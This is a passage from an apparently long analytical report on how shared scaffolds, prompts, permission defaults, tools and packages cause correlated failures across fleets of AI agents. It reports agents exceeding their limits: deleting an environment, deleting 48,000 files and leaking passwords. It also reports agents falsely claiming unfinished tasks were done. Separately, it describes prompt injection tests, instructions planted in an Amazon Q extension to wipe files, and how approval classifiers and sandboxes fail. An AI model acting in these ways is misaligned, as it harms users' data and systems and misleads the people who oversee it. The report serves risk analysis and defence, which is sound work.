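The solve rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no statistically significant upward trend. One of the earliest releases, 0.0.14, had the highest rate. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The newer releases had longer prompts and took more turns, and the scaffold resends the prompt and the whole history on every turn.

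Some of the variation in solve rates is chance. Two runs of the same task on the same release had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. If a run solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average variance of a single run is half of 0.123, or about 0.06. Over the 100 runs for each release, this gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The solve rates of 35 identical releases would therefore typically span about 10 points. The actual span was 16, so some releases probably were better than others, but many of the smaller rises and falls may be noise. Ben Sghaier and colleagues are more confident that the changes came from the scaffold, citing the agreement between runs as evidence.

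The 35 releases also exclude the worst one, version 0.0.11, which took away most of the agent's tools. The researchers left it out because its runs were not representative. That makes sense for studying a trend, but fleet operators have to worry about such releases. Dan and colleagues likewise repaired the system images on which Pi or OpenCode would not install before they began their comparison. Such studies can therefore understate how much damage a faulty shared scaffold can do.

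Ordinary software tests catch few of these problems. Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, but none measures how well the agent does on realistic tasks. Every harmful change that Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced had passed the project's checks. In one case, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how tool results appear to the model. Token use rose sharply in that release, while the solve rate stayed the same.

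Updates can spread quickly because most command-line coding agents either install them automatically or prompt users to install them. The five open-source scaffolds in the study had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Qwen Code had 10, but that count seems to include test builds. Fewer than 50 of its 288 releases were stable, which is one or two a week.

Defects can also pass from one product to another when developers copy code. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, so any defect in the copied code could affect users of both products until each team fixed it.

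### Instructions that reach every session

A system prompt is easier to change than a model because a developer only has to edit text. If the prompt is part of a program on the user's computer, the new text arrives with the next update, but if the company keeps it on its own server, the edit can take effect in every session from the next request.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had two server-side incidents in 2025. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. In a statement reproduced by Neowin (2025), xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the bot then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised stricter reviews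 and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

The second incident began less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot unexpectedly restored deprecated instructions. The bot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and the update was live for 16 hours. This time the instructions entered through a code change, so a rule requiring review of prompt edits might not have caught them.

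Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of the instructions, including one that told the bot to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that in your response". This instruction could be harmless in a reply to a post about cooking but disastrous in a reply to an extremist.

xAI blamed the July incident on the prompt rather than the model. Both of its statements concern the bot on X, and people could still use Grok privately after the company froze the bot's account. The faulty instructions therefore seem to have reached one product rather than everything that ran on Grok's weights, though this rests on xAI's own investigation. Prompt edits can also spread repairs just as quickly. On 15 July, in an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), xAI said that it had changed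 Grok 4's prompts to correct two other problems. One of them was a habit of searching for Musk's or xAI's opinions when a user asked what Grok thought.

A prompt can also cause errors when its wording is too broad. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a line that Anthropic added to the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024. The line told Claude never to describe reports of events after the cutoff date of its training data as unverified or as rumours. They suggest that Anthropic added it because Claude had been confusing users who asked about recent news. But some recent reports really are rumours, and the instruction applied to those too. It would have affected only conversations in Anthropic's own interface about recent events. A company that used the same weights through the API might have had no system prompt from Anthropic.

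Deployers can also spread an instruction by copying it. A developer may start from a template in a tutorial or borrow a rules file, which is a text file in a software project that gives an agent standing instructions. Suppose many companies copy a file that tells agents to retry a failed payment immediately. If a payment service slows down, all their agents will send it extra requests at the same moment, even if the companies use different models and scaffolds.

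Written instructions are easy to reuse. Vats and Golev gave both of their models the same four sets of working instructions under all three scaffolds, adapting only a short passage to each scaffold's tools. But copies don't update with the original, so if the author corrects a mistake, every deployer still has to find and change its own copy. Copies also diverge as people edit them, which weakens the correlation over time. It is unknown how many agents in real use share copied instructions, so the importance of this route can only be inferred.

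### Three changes to Claude Code

In early 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was getting worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three separate changes, which affected Claude Code, Cowork and the company's kit for building agents. Customers who called the same models through the API saw no decline, which suggests that the cause was the software around the model rather than the weights.

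On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned so long that the program appeared frozen. Users could choose another level, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the new default. Many users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug in how Claude Code shortened its history. The scaffold normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to remove older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them cheaper to resume, but the bug removed it on every later turn as well. Agents in those sessions kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind their earlier choices, and they became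 forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also prevented Anthropic from reusing stored context, which the company believes made users reach their usage limits faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Later, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed that this line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Because the line hurt both models, an operator could not have avoided the drop by moving half its agents from one to the other.

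The three changes were hard to detect because each affected different sessions at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing this from normal variation in user feedback. InfoQ (2026) attributes part of the delay to staff using different builds from the public. The history bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review with enough surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

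A small decline shared across a fleet can be easy to miss. Suppose a fleet does 1,000 similar tasks a day and normally fails 300 of them, and a bad prompt line causes three more failures per hundred tasks. Daily failures would rise to about 330, but chance alone moves the total by about 15, so the first bad day would not look very unusual. With 100,000 tasks a day, failures would rise from 30,000 to 33,000, while chance variation would be only about 145. The larger operator could detect the decline within a day if it knew which tasks had failed. Providers often don't know, because users see the finished work and many never report problems.

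Users' own records can help reveal shared faults. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing more than 230,000 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. InfoQ notes that the findings fit the faults Anthropic described, although the company's account does not confirm every claim in the audit.

### What limits the spread

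A fault in an installed scaffold affects only the agents running the faulty versions, so some users advise staying on an older version after a bad release. Doing so also delays fixes for the older version's own defects. Automatic updates leave fewer versions in use, and a prompt stored on a server may have only one version in use, because every session can receive the current text.

Local settings limit how far a fault spreads, too. Developers who had chosen their own reasoning effort in Claude Code did not get the lower default, but most users had not chosen one. Differences between setups can also hide faults from the people who could fix them, as happened when Anthropic's staff used their own builds. The company has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version.

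Different models can react differently to the same fault. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models under several scaffolds on four sets of safety questions. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options in the process. The options appeared in half of 150 sampled inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five of the inputs at any position in the next step.

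Average safety scores fell by 7.3 percentage points under the map-reduce scaffold, which breaks up the question, and by less than one point under each of two scaffolds that don't. But on questions that tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras warns that changing the question format can change a score without changing how safe a model is. Averages can also hide opposite changes like these, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results overall.

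Some models are more sensitive to the scaffold than others. In the comparison by Dan and colleagues, the solve rates of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two percentage points across the three scaffolds, while Inkling solved 91.6% of tasks under OpenCode but only 84.1% under Pi. A mixed fleet may therefore be less affected by a faulty scaffold than a fleet running one sensitive model, but an operator can't assume this without testing each model, and a missing tool will stop any model that needs it.

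Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately. It also plans to roll out changes gradually if they might reduce the quality of the agent's work, so that a fault reaches a small share of users first. Gradual rollouts work well for faults that appear at once, such as a missing tool. But the history bug took effect only after an hour of idleness, so a brief trial with active users could have missed it.

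## Product defaults and permission settings

A scaffold's defaults include permission settings, which control what actions need approval, what files and passwords the agent can use, and who can connect to it. Many users never change these settings, so most of a fleet can end up with the ones a single vendor chose.

### The default effect

One of the best-measured examples of a default's effect comes from the retirement savings plan at a large American health-care and insurance company. New employees had to sign up for the plan until 1 April 1998, when the company began enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. It put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a conservative investment, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, once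 each group had been there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one.

The default also influenced how people saved. In the later group, 76% of participants contributed exactly 3%, compared with 11% in the earlier group. Counting non-participants, 61% of the later group had both the default rate and the default fund, compared with only 1% of earlier hires. Madrian and Shea calculated that the extra participants could explain why about 53% of the later group was at the 3% rate, but the actual share was 65%. The default therefore probably lowered the savings of some people who would have joined anyway. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as the company's advice.

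Automatic enrolment also made participation more similar across pay groups. Rates had ranged from 13% to 68%, but under the new default they ranged from 80% to 95%. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that half of participants under automatic enrolment still had the default contribution rate and fund after three years.

Software defaults can spread faster than the pension default, which applied only to new hires. A vendor's update can also change a setting for existing users, as happened with Claude Code's reasoning effort. Administrators can choose a default for a whole company, and developers who copy a template copy its settings.

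### Approval mode

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Many users turned this off as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People may be less likely to keep this default than a default pension contribution because approval prompts interrupt them all day, while a contribution takes no effort once it has started. Experienced users also stopped the agent mid-task more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so some of them had switched from checking every action to watching and stepping in.

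Users who change a default setting often change it in similar ways. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Many users had written rules that allowed any Python or Node program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A fleet may therefore still be fairly uniform even if all its users have changed their settings.

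Users who keep the prompts often approve them by reflex. They approved 97% of the prompts in Claude Code, although most of the actions were probably safe. In a study Anthropic paid for, 1,053 testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a bad instruction in a scaffold update led thousands of agents to propose the same harmful command, most users would probably let it run.

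On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. People who had pinned another mode kept it, and enterprise and API customers at first had to opt in. Some companies had already switched all their staff at once. Garner Health, for example, used its administrator settings to make auto mode the default for its 550 employees.

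The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Willison agrees that it is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% would still have got through. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's records of real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

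Auto mode reduces the average damage, but it could make the remaining failures more correlated. If 1,000 agents proposed the same dangerous command on the same day, about 864 of their users would approve it, based on the approval rate in Anthropic's study. If auto mode's classifier always produced the same result for the same command, there would be an 89% chance that none of the commands ran and an 11% chance that all 1,000 did. The expected number would fall from 864 to 110, but the worst case would be slightly worse. In practice, the classifier's output also depends on the user's intent and the environment, so its results for one command would vary somewhat across the fleet.

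### Sandbox scope and inherited credentials

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that limits what the agent's commands can reach, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands can usually reach everything the user's account can.

Permission settings matter when a command reaches further than anyone intended, as in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a folder that points to another folder elsewhere on the disk, so a deletion that follows it can remove files outside the project. If a popular development tool began creating junctions in project folders, agents on many machines might make this mistake in the same week. A sandbox restricted to the project folder would protect files outside it even if an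 agent made this mistake.

Agents often inherit their user's credentials as well. A program started from a developer's terminal normally receives the environment variables set there, which may include passwords and access keys. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the machine's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. A vendor could trigger the same behaviour across a fleet by renaming the file in an update, although the damage would depend on which credentials each developer had stored there.

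Inherited permissions were also central to a dispute over Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In December 2025, a disruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending. The Financial Times later reported, citing four Amazon employees, that Kiro had caused it. elmerdata's *When the Firm Becomes the Monoculture* recounts the newspaper's version, in which the agent ran into a problem, deleted the environment to rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, employees also told the newspaper that Amazon gives its AI tools the same permissions as their operators. They said the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

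Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and it denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

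The two accounts are partly compatible, because the employees described what the agent did and Amazon described the access that allowed the disruption. Neither describes a correlated failure, since only one agent and one service were involved. elmerdata argues that the risk grows when a company steers all its engineers towards one tool, as Amazon had done with Kiro the month before, because any mistake in the tool's access can then recur wherever they use it. The mistake in this case would recur across the company only if many engineers had overly broad roles, and there is no public evidence that they did.

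### Network exposure

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that connects to services such as email and calendars. Its users control it through a program called the gateway, which normally accepts connections only from the same machine. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that the number of gateways visible on the public internet grew from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week in late January 2026. The security firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *ASTELD* (2026) puts the number above 500,000 by late March.

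Researchers disagreed about whether the default was to blame. Techzine reported SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw listened on all networks by default, but Censys and a security advisory published by GitLab describe the default as local-only. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* offers an explanation based on a check of the code. The gateway was local-only when people installed OpenClaw directly on a computer, but open to the network when they used its template for Docker, which packages programs into isolated containers.

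Docker users had a practical reason to open OpenClaw's gateway to outside traffic. Under Docker's usual networking, outside traffic can't reach a local-only gateway inside a container, according to OpenClaw's documentation. The hosting company E2B uses the open setting in its OpenClaw instructions for a similar reason, along with a login token. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of 17,470 gateways were on cloud or hosting infrastructure, and concluded that most were deliberate server installations. The local-only default may have protected many people who ran OpenClaw on their own computers, but it didn't suit people who wanted remote access, and many of them changed it in the same way.

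Most of the exposed gateways that Censys found still required a token, so they were not necessarily compromised. But a newly published flaw could let attackers into thousands of them within days. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% of the deployments it observed were vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine's account of the same research gives 63%. OpenClaw's developers had fixed the known flaws by the end of January, but 78% of the exposed gateways still displayed one of the project's earlier names, which suggests that they ran older versions. Just under half used the default port, which made them easier to find. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, but this does not show that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

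The current defaults are stricter. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* says the gateway is local-only on ordinary machines. In a container, it listens on all networks, but it won't start that way unless the user has set up authentication.

### Memory and restarts

Two defaults can be reasonable separately but fail together. Companies often run agents in containers, which the container software can stop or replace at any time. Agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build scaffolds, are designed on the assumption that conversations and unfinished tasks will survive. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines this conflict in 433 open-source systems built with LangGraph, a popular framework. The table shows how many systems had each fault, out of those the researchers could judge.

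| Event | What goes wrong | Systems with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent process restarts | Saved conversations, paused tasks or memories disappear | 99 of 265 |
| Update replaces the container | The same records disappear | 110 of 265 |
| Container stops | LangGraph's server has too little time to finish its work | 8 of 8 |
| LangGraph's server crashes | It does not restart | 6 of 7 |
| Sudden kill | Rented sandboxes or other paid resources keep running | 14 of 22 |

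The third fault comes directly from a default. LangGraph's production server can take up to 180 seconds to finish its running tasks after receiving a stop signal, but Docker kills it after 10 seconds unless someone changes the limit. None of the eight systems had changed it. Mastouri and colleagues also found 13 attempts by developers to fix how their agents shut down, 11 of which left the 10-second limit in place.

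To check their reading of the code, the researchers ran 12 of the systems and triggered restarts, crashes and other events. They had predicted 16 failures, and 14 occurred. Both exceptions were in one system, whose downloaded image contained safeguards not visible in its code.

An urgent security update or a cloud company's maintenance could restart many such agents within a few hours. Of the 56 judged systems that pause for a person's input, 23 would lose the paused task. Recovery can also cause trouble because LangGraph repeats the interrupted step when it resumes, so an agent that had sent a payment just before the restart might send it again. How often this happens to real fleets is unknown, since the study covered one framework and public projects, and different companies usually restart their agents at different times.

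### Causing errors and enlarging them

Docker's 10-second limit can cause a failure by itself when a container stops, whereas permission settings usually determine how much damage an agent's error can do. This difference affects whether a default makes failures correlated.

In a fleet of 1,000 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of attempting something harmful on any day, about ten agents a day would do damage under a permissive default that stops no attempts, compared with about one under a strict default that stops nine out of ten. The permissive default makes damage ten times as common, but it does not make the agents' failures correlated, because the setting is the same every day and so adds no covariance in the covariance identity.

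The result changes if the attempts have a common cause. Suppose a malicious web page leads all 1,000 agents to try the same harmful action on the same morning. About 100 succeed under the strict default and all 1,000 under the permissive one, so the permissive default makes the correlated failure ten times larger, although it did not cause it. A default can also create correlation if a vendor changes it for everyone at once, because every agent's risk then rises or falls on the same day.

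Permission settings can change how often an agent follows malicious instructions, even when the model's weights stay the same. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid such instructions in content that agents would read, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, followed them in 19.0% of 720 attempts with full access and in 5.8% under a mode that reviews its actions. Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% in Claude Code, even with permission checks bypassed, so changing the model and scaffold together made a bigger difference in this test than changing the permission setting. OpenAI has since updated its review mode, so the 5.8% rate may have changed.

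Safe defaults also spread because developers leave them unchanged. LangGraph saves an agent's progress after every step unless a developer turns this off. Mastouri and colleagues found that eight of the nine systems where this setting mattered had kept the default, so they would lose at most the last step if killed suddenly.

Tightening a default can also stop many agents at once. OpenClaw's developers released stricter security settings on 23 February 2026, and the next day a user reported that the gateway would not start in Docker. OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw Docker Startup Failure* (2026) attributes the failure to older setup guides that still assumed the looser settings. It cites only that one report, so the number of affected users is unknown. Owners can notice a gateway that won't start more easily than one that is open to the internet, which appears to work normally.

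## Shared tools, connectors and software packages

A tool usually belongs to someone other than the agent's operator, and agents on many different models and scaffolds may call it. A fault in the tool, or in the software that connects to it, can therefore affect agents that have nothing else in common.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose a shop's agent has to check whether a customer has already received a refund. The model cannot contact the payment service directly, so it writes a request with the tool's name and the order number. The scaffold sends this request to a connector, a program that turns it into a call the payment service accepts. The service looks up the order, the connector converts the reply, and the scaffold adds the result to the model's context.

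Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any compatible scaffold use the same connector. The standard calls a connector a server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains that a server gives each tool a unique name and a description of its inputs, and that the model decides when to call the tool. The payment company can write one connector that serves agents on every model.

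A common standard also spreads mistakes. Since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, so a misleading tool description is more likely to reach many users. The standard itself can also change. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, breaking changes could once come without warning, but a new policy requires at least 12 months' notice before a feature is removed. The policy covers only the protocol, so a payment company, for example, can still change its own responses without notice.

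A fault at any point on this path reaches every agent that depends on that point.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Agents exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Service outage | An error, or no reply | All that call the service, through any connector |
| Expired credential | A refusal | All that use the credential, often one deployer's |
| Changed response format | An error, or a missing or misread value | All whose connector expects the old format |
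| Wrong answer marked as a success | A normal-looking result | All that request the affected data |
| Compromised release | Often normal results | Those on machines that install it |

An outage or expired credential gives the agent an error, so it usually stops or looks for another way. A wrong answer marked as a success is harder to notice because the agent gets no error. If a shared payment service wrongly returned "no refund issued" for every order for an hour, agents at hundreds of shops might refund customers a second time, and each agent's log would look normal.

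A change in the format of a connector's responses can cause an obvious error or go unnoticed. The Model Context Protocol (2025) lets a connector publish an output schema, a description of what a valid response looks like, so that the scaffold can reject a response that doesn't fit. This would catch a price sent as text instead of a number, but not one sent in cents instead of dollars, because both are numbers.

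The connector's author also influences whether the model receives an error. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, distinguishes a tool error, which is returned to the model as a result it can respond to, from a protocol error, which never reaches the model. The older rules allowed an expired date in a booking request to be treated as either. A proposal to amend the protocol warned that tasks were failing because models did not get feedback they could have used to correct themselves. If a popular connector reports such mistakes as protocol errors, no model that uses it can correct them.

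### How agents respond to broken tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of broken tools on 327 simulated retail tasks. Agents had to search a library of 1,665 tools for the ones they needed, and a typical task took about 25 turns. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when the researchers left the useful tools alone. It solved about 30% when they replaced enough tools to leave only one route to the answer, and 11.4% when that route was the longest.

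Some of the replacement tools returned an explicit error, some returned a wrong value without warning (such as a refund status of "tuna"), and some did a related but different job. All four models in this comparison did worst with the silent wrong values. In a test that mixed the three kinds of replacement, agents fed the output of a silently broken tool into a later tool call in 42.2% of cases, but never did this with an error message. A real service is more likely to return a plausible wrong status than "tuna", so real silent faults may be even harder for agents to notice.

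The models also failed in different ways. With broken tools in the library, GPT-5.4 gave up in about 81% of its failed tasks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash was still searching at the end of 85% of its failed tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B mostly gave wrong answers. These patterns also appeared without the broken tools, so they seem characteristic of the models. In a mixed fleet, one faulty tool could therefore look like several unrelated problems, with some agents refusing tasks, others running up high bills and the rest giving wrong answers.

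Some error messages don't show whether an action took effect, so an agent that sends a payment and gets an error may not know whether the payment went through. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on this problem in a simulated world of nine apps. When an agent tried to change something, the app returned the same server error whether or not it had made the change. The average success rate fell from 69.5% to 56.6%.

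Agents also made more false claims with the faulty tool. They reported an unfinished task as done, or claimed an action they had never taken, in 39.8% of runs, up from 27.4% in the clean setting. Most of these false claims would therefore have happened without the fault. An operator who relies on agents' own reports during a tool failure will still underestimate how many tasks have failed.

Agents mishandled the ambiguous error in up to half of the runs, usually by repeating the change without checking whether the first attempt had worked. In 41.3% of the mishandled runs, the change took effect twice, and in another 51.2% the app rejected the repeated request. A payment service that rejects duplicates can therefore keep every agent that calls it from paying twice, whatever model the agent uses.

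### Faults in dependencies and integrations

Experiments plant their faults deliberately, so they can't show which faults are common. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines faults that developers reported. The researchers collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 open-source Python agent projects, then analysed a sample of 385 by hand.

The categories in their taxonomy add up to 370 faults. Of these, 72 (19%) involved software dependencies or the agent's runtime environment, such as missing or incompatible packages. Another 62 (17%) involved tools and integrations, including malformed requests, failed logins and wrong database settings. Together, the two groups account for just over a third of the faults.

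Among the faults for which Shah and colleagues recorded a root cause, mismatched data formats accounted for 28.0% and changes in outside libraries for 21.9%. In one example, an update to OpenAI's client library removed support for a timeout setting that Microsoft's AutoGen framework used, so agents' requests failed. Everyone who used that version of AutoGen with the updated library was exposed. Other dependency faults affect fewer users. CrewAI, another framework, required a package that does not support Windows, so installation failed there but could succeed on other systems.

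Changes to external services caused only 3.3% of the faults, and misconfigured credentials caused 1.4%. But these shares, like the figures from Zhang and colleagues on coding tools, count bug reports rather than affected agents. Less obvious faults are also probably underrepresented, because developers are more likely to notice a package that won't install than a wrong value.

### Compromised releases

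Attackers can turn a software update into a common cause of failure. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single interface to models from many companies, so an operator might install it to avoid depending on one model. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions containing malware that collected passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised security scanner that the project used to check its code.

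PyPI is the main public registry of Python packages. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM also reports a window of about 40 minutes. The download counts differ by a factor of about 2.5, mostly because they cover different periods.

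The number of machines harmed is lower than these figures, because automated build systems may download a package many times and the malware in one of the two versions ran only if the user ran LiteLLM's proxy server. The other version's malware ran during installation. FutureSearch counts 23,142 installations of that version with pip, Python's standard installer, and treats each as a compromised environment. It is unclear how many organisations suffered losses.

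Some people installed LiteLLM without knowing it. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), FutureSearch noticed the attack because an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed the package as an indirect dependency. The malware was designed to go unnoticed, but a bug made it start copies of itself until computers were overloaded. Without that bug, the malicious versions might have stayed available for longer.

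A similar attack hit Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript projects, on 26 August 2025. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's own account, reports that malicious versions were available for four hours. These versions searched users' computers for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools installed there, and uploaded the results to public pages on GitHub. Nx had about 6 million installs a week, or about 143,000 every four hours on average. That is a rough upper limit on exposure, since many installs would have been of older versions.

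Two days after the attack, according to the security company StepSecurity, attackers were using the stolen credentials to make organisations' private code public. Strumpflohner does not say how many victims there were.

The third case affected an AI agent directly. In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the VS Code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the code included instructions for the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the compromised extension on 17 July and discovered the problem six days later.

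AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an attacker's code shipped in one version of the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment. Everyone who had installed that version was exposed, though AWS did not publish the number of installations. Every copy contained the same code and the same error, so an attacker who had avoided the error could have harmed many of those users at once.

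### Why changing the model leaves the exposure in place

If an operator moves half its agents from Claude to GPT but keeps the same tools, a wrong refund status from the payment service will still reach both halves. Malware in a package can run during installation, before any model processes any input, so a fleet that used five companies' models through LiteLLM would have been as exposed as a fleet that used one company's.

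Switching to another version of the same product may not help either. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in software shared by the Amazon Q plugins for four code editors. The flaw could let a malicious project run commands on a user's machine if the user opened the project and agreed to trust it. A company whose engineers used all four editors would still have had the same flaw in each plugin.

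The choice of model does affect how well agents handle a fault. In Lia and Dipta's test, the ambiguous error lowered Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 83.1% to 64.4%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only fell from 96.6% to 96.2%, and GPT-6 Astra's did not fall at all. Upgrading the model might therefore prevent many failures of this kind. But agents in the test could check the app's records to see whether a change had gone through, and even a better model can't do that if the records are wrong or the service is down. Similarly, in He and Yu's simulated votes, described earlier, three different models approved almost as many unsafe actions as three copies of one model when all of them relied on one corrupted source.

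### What keeps the reach below 100%

Operators can pin a package by telling the installer to use one exact version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the attack were unpinned, so at least half still used an older, safe version. LiteLLM's official Docker image used pinned dependencies and was unaffected.

FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. This is compatible with the more reassuring finding above because a package usually accepts a range of versions, while an application that uses it can have a lock file that records the exact versions to install. The lock file protects only that application, so a new user who installs the same package without one may still get the latest release.

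PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and Nx, which were available for only a few hours. A similar delay would not have been enough for the Amazon Q extension, because six days passed before anyone noticed the problem. Cooldowns and pinning can delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for known vulnerabilities as well.

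An agent that caches earlier results, or keeps copies of them, can continue working through an outage. If it saved the day's exchange rates at 9 a.m., it doesn't need the currency service at noon. But a cache can also preserve a fault after someone has fixed it at the source. Strumpflohner told Nx users to clear their package caches for this reason, and AWS had to ask customers to remove the faulty extension because withdrawing it did not delete existing copies.

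Differences between tasks protect agents too. Suppose 1,000 agents are connected to a shipping tool that fails for an hour. If 300 of them need the tool during that hour and 100 of those have a usable saved result, the fault affects 200 agents, or 20% of the fleet. If the rare common cause in the earlier example stopped a random 20% of the agents each time instead of all of them, the correlation would fall from about 0.09 to about 0.004, because it varies roughly with the square of the share affected. The standard deviation of the daily failure count would fall from about 31 to 7.

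This protection weakens when agents follow the same schedule. If all 1,000 agents check their deliveries at 9 a.m., a five-minute fault then can affect every agent without a saved result.

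## Shared retrieval sources, memory and message channels

A working tool can still cause many agents to fail together through the text it returns. Retrieval finds documents and adds passages from them to a model's context. Agents that retrieve the same false passage can make the same mistake, even if they run on different models.

### From a query to a passage

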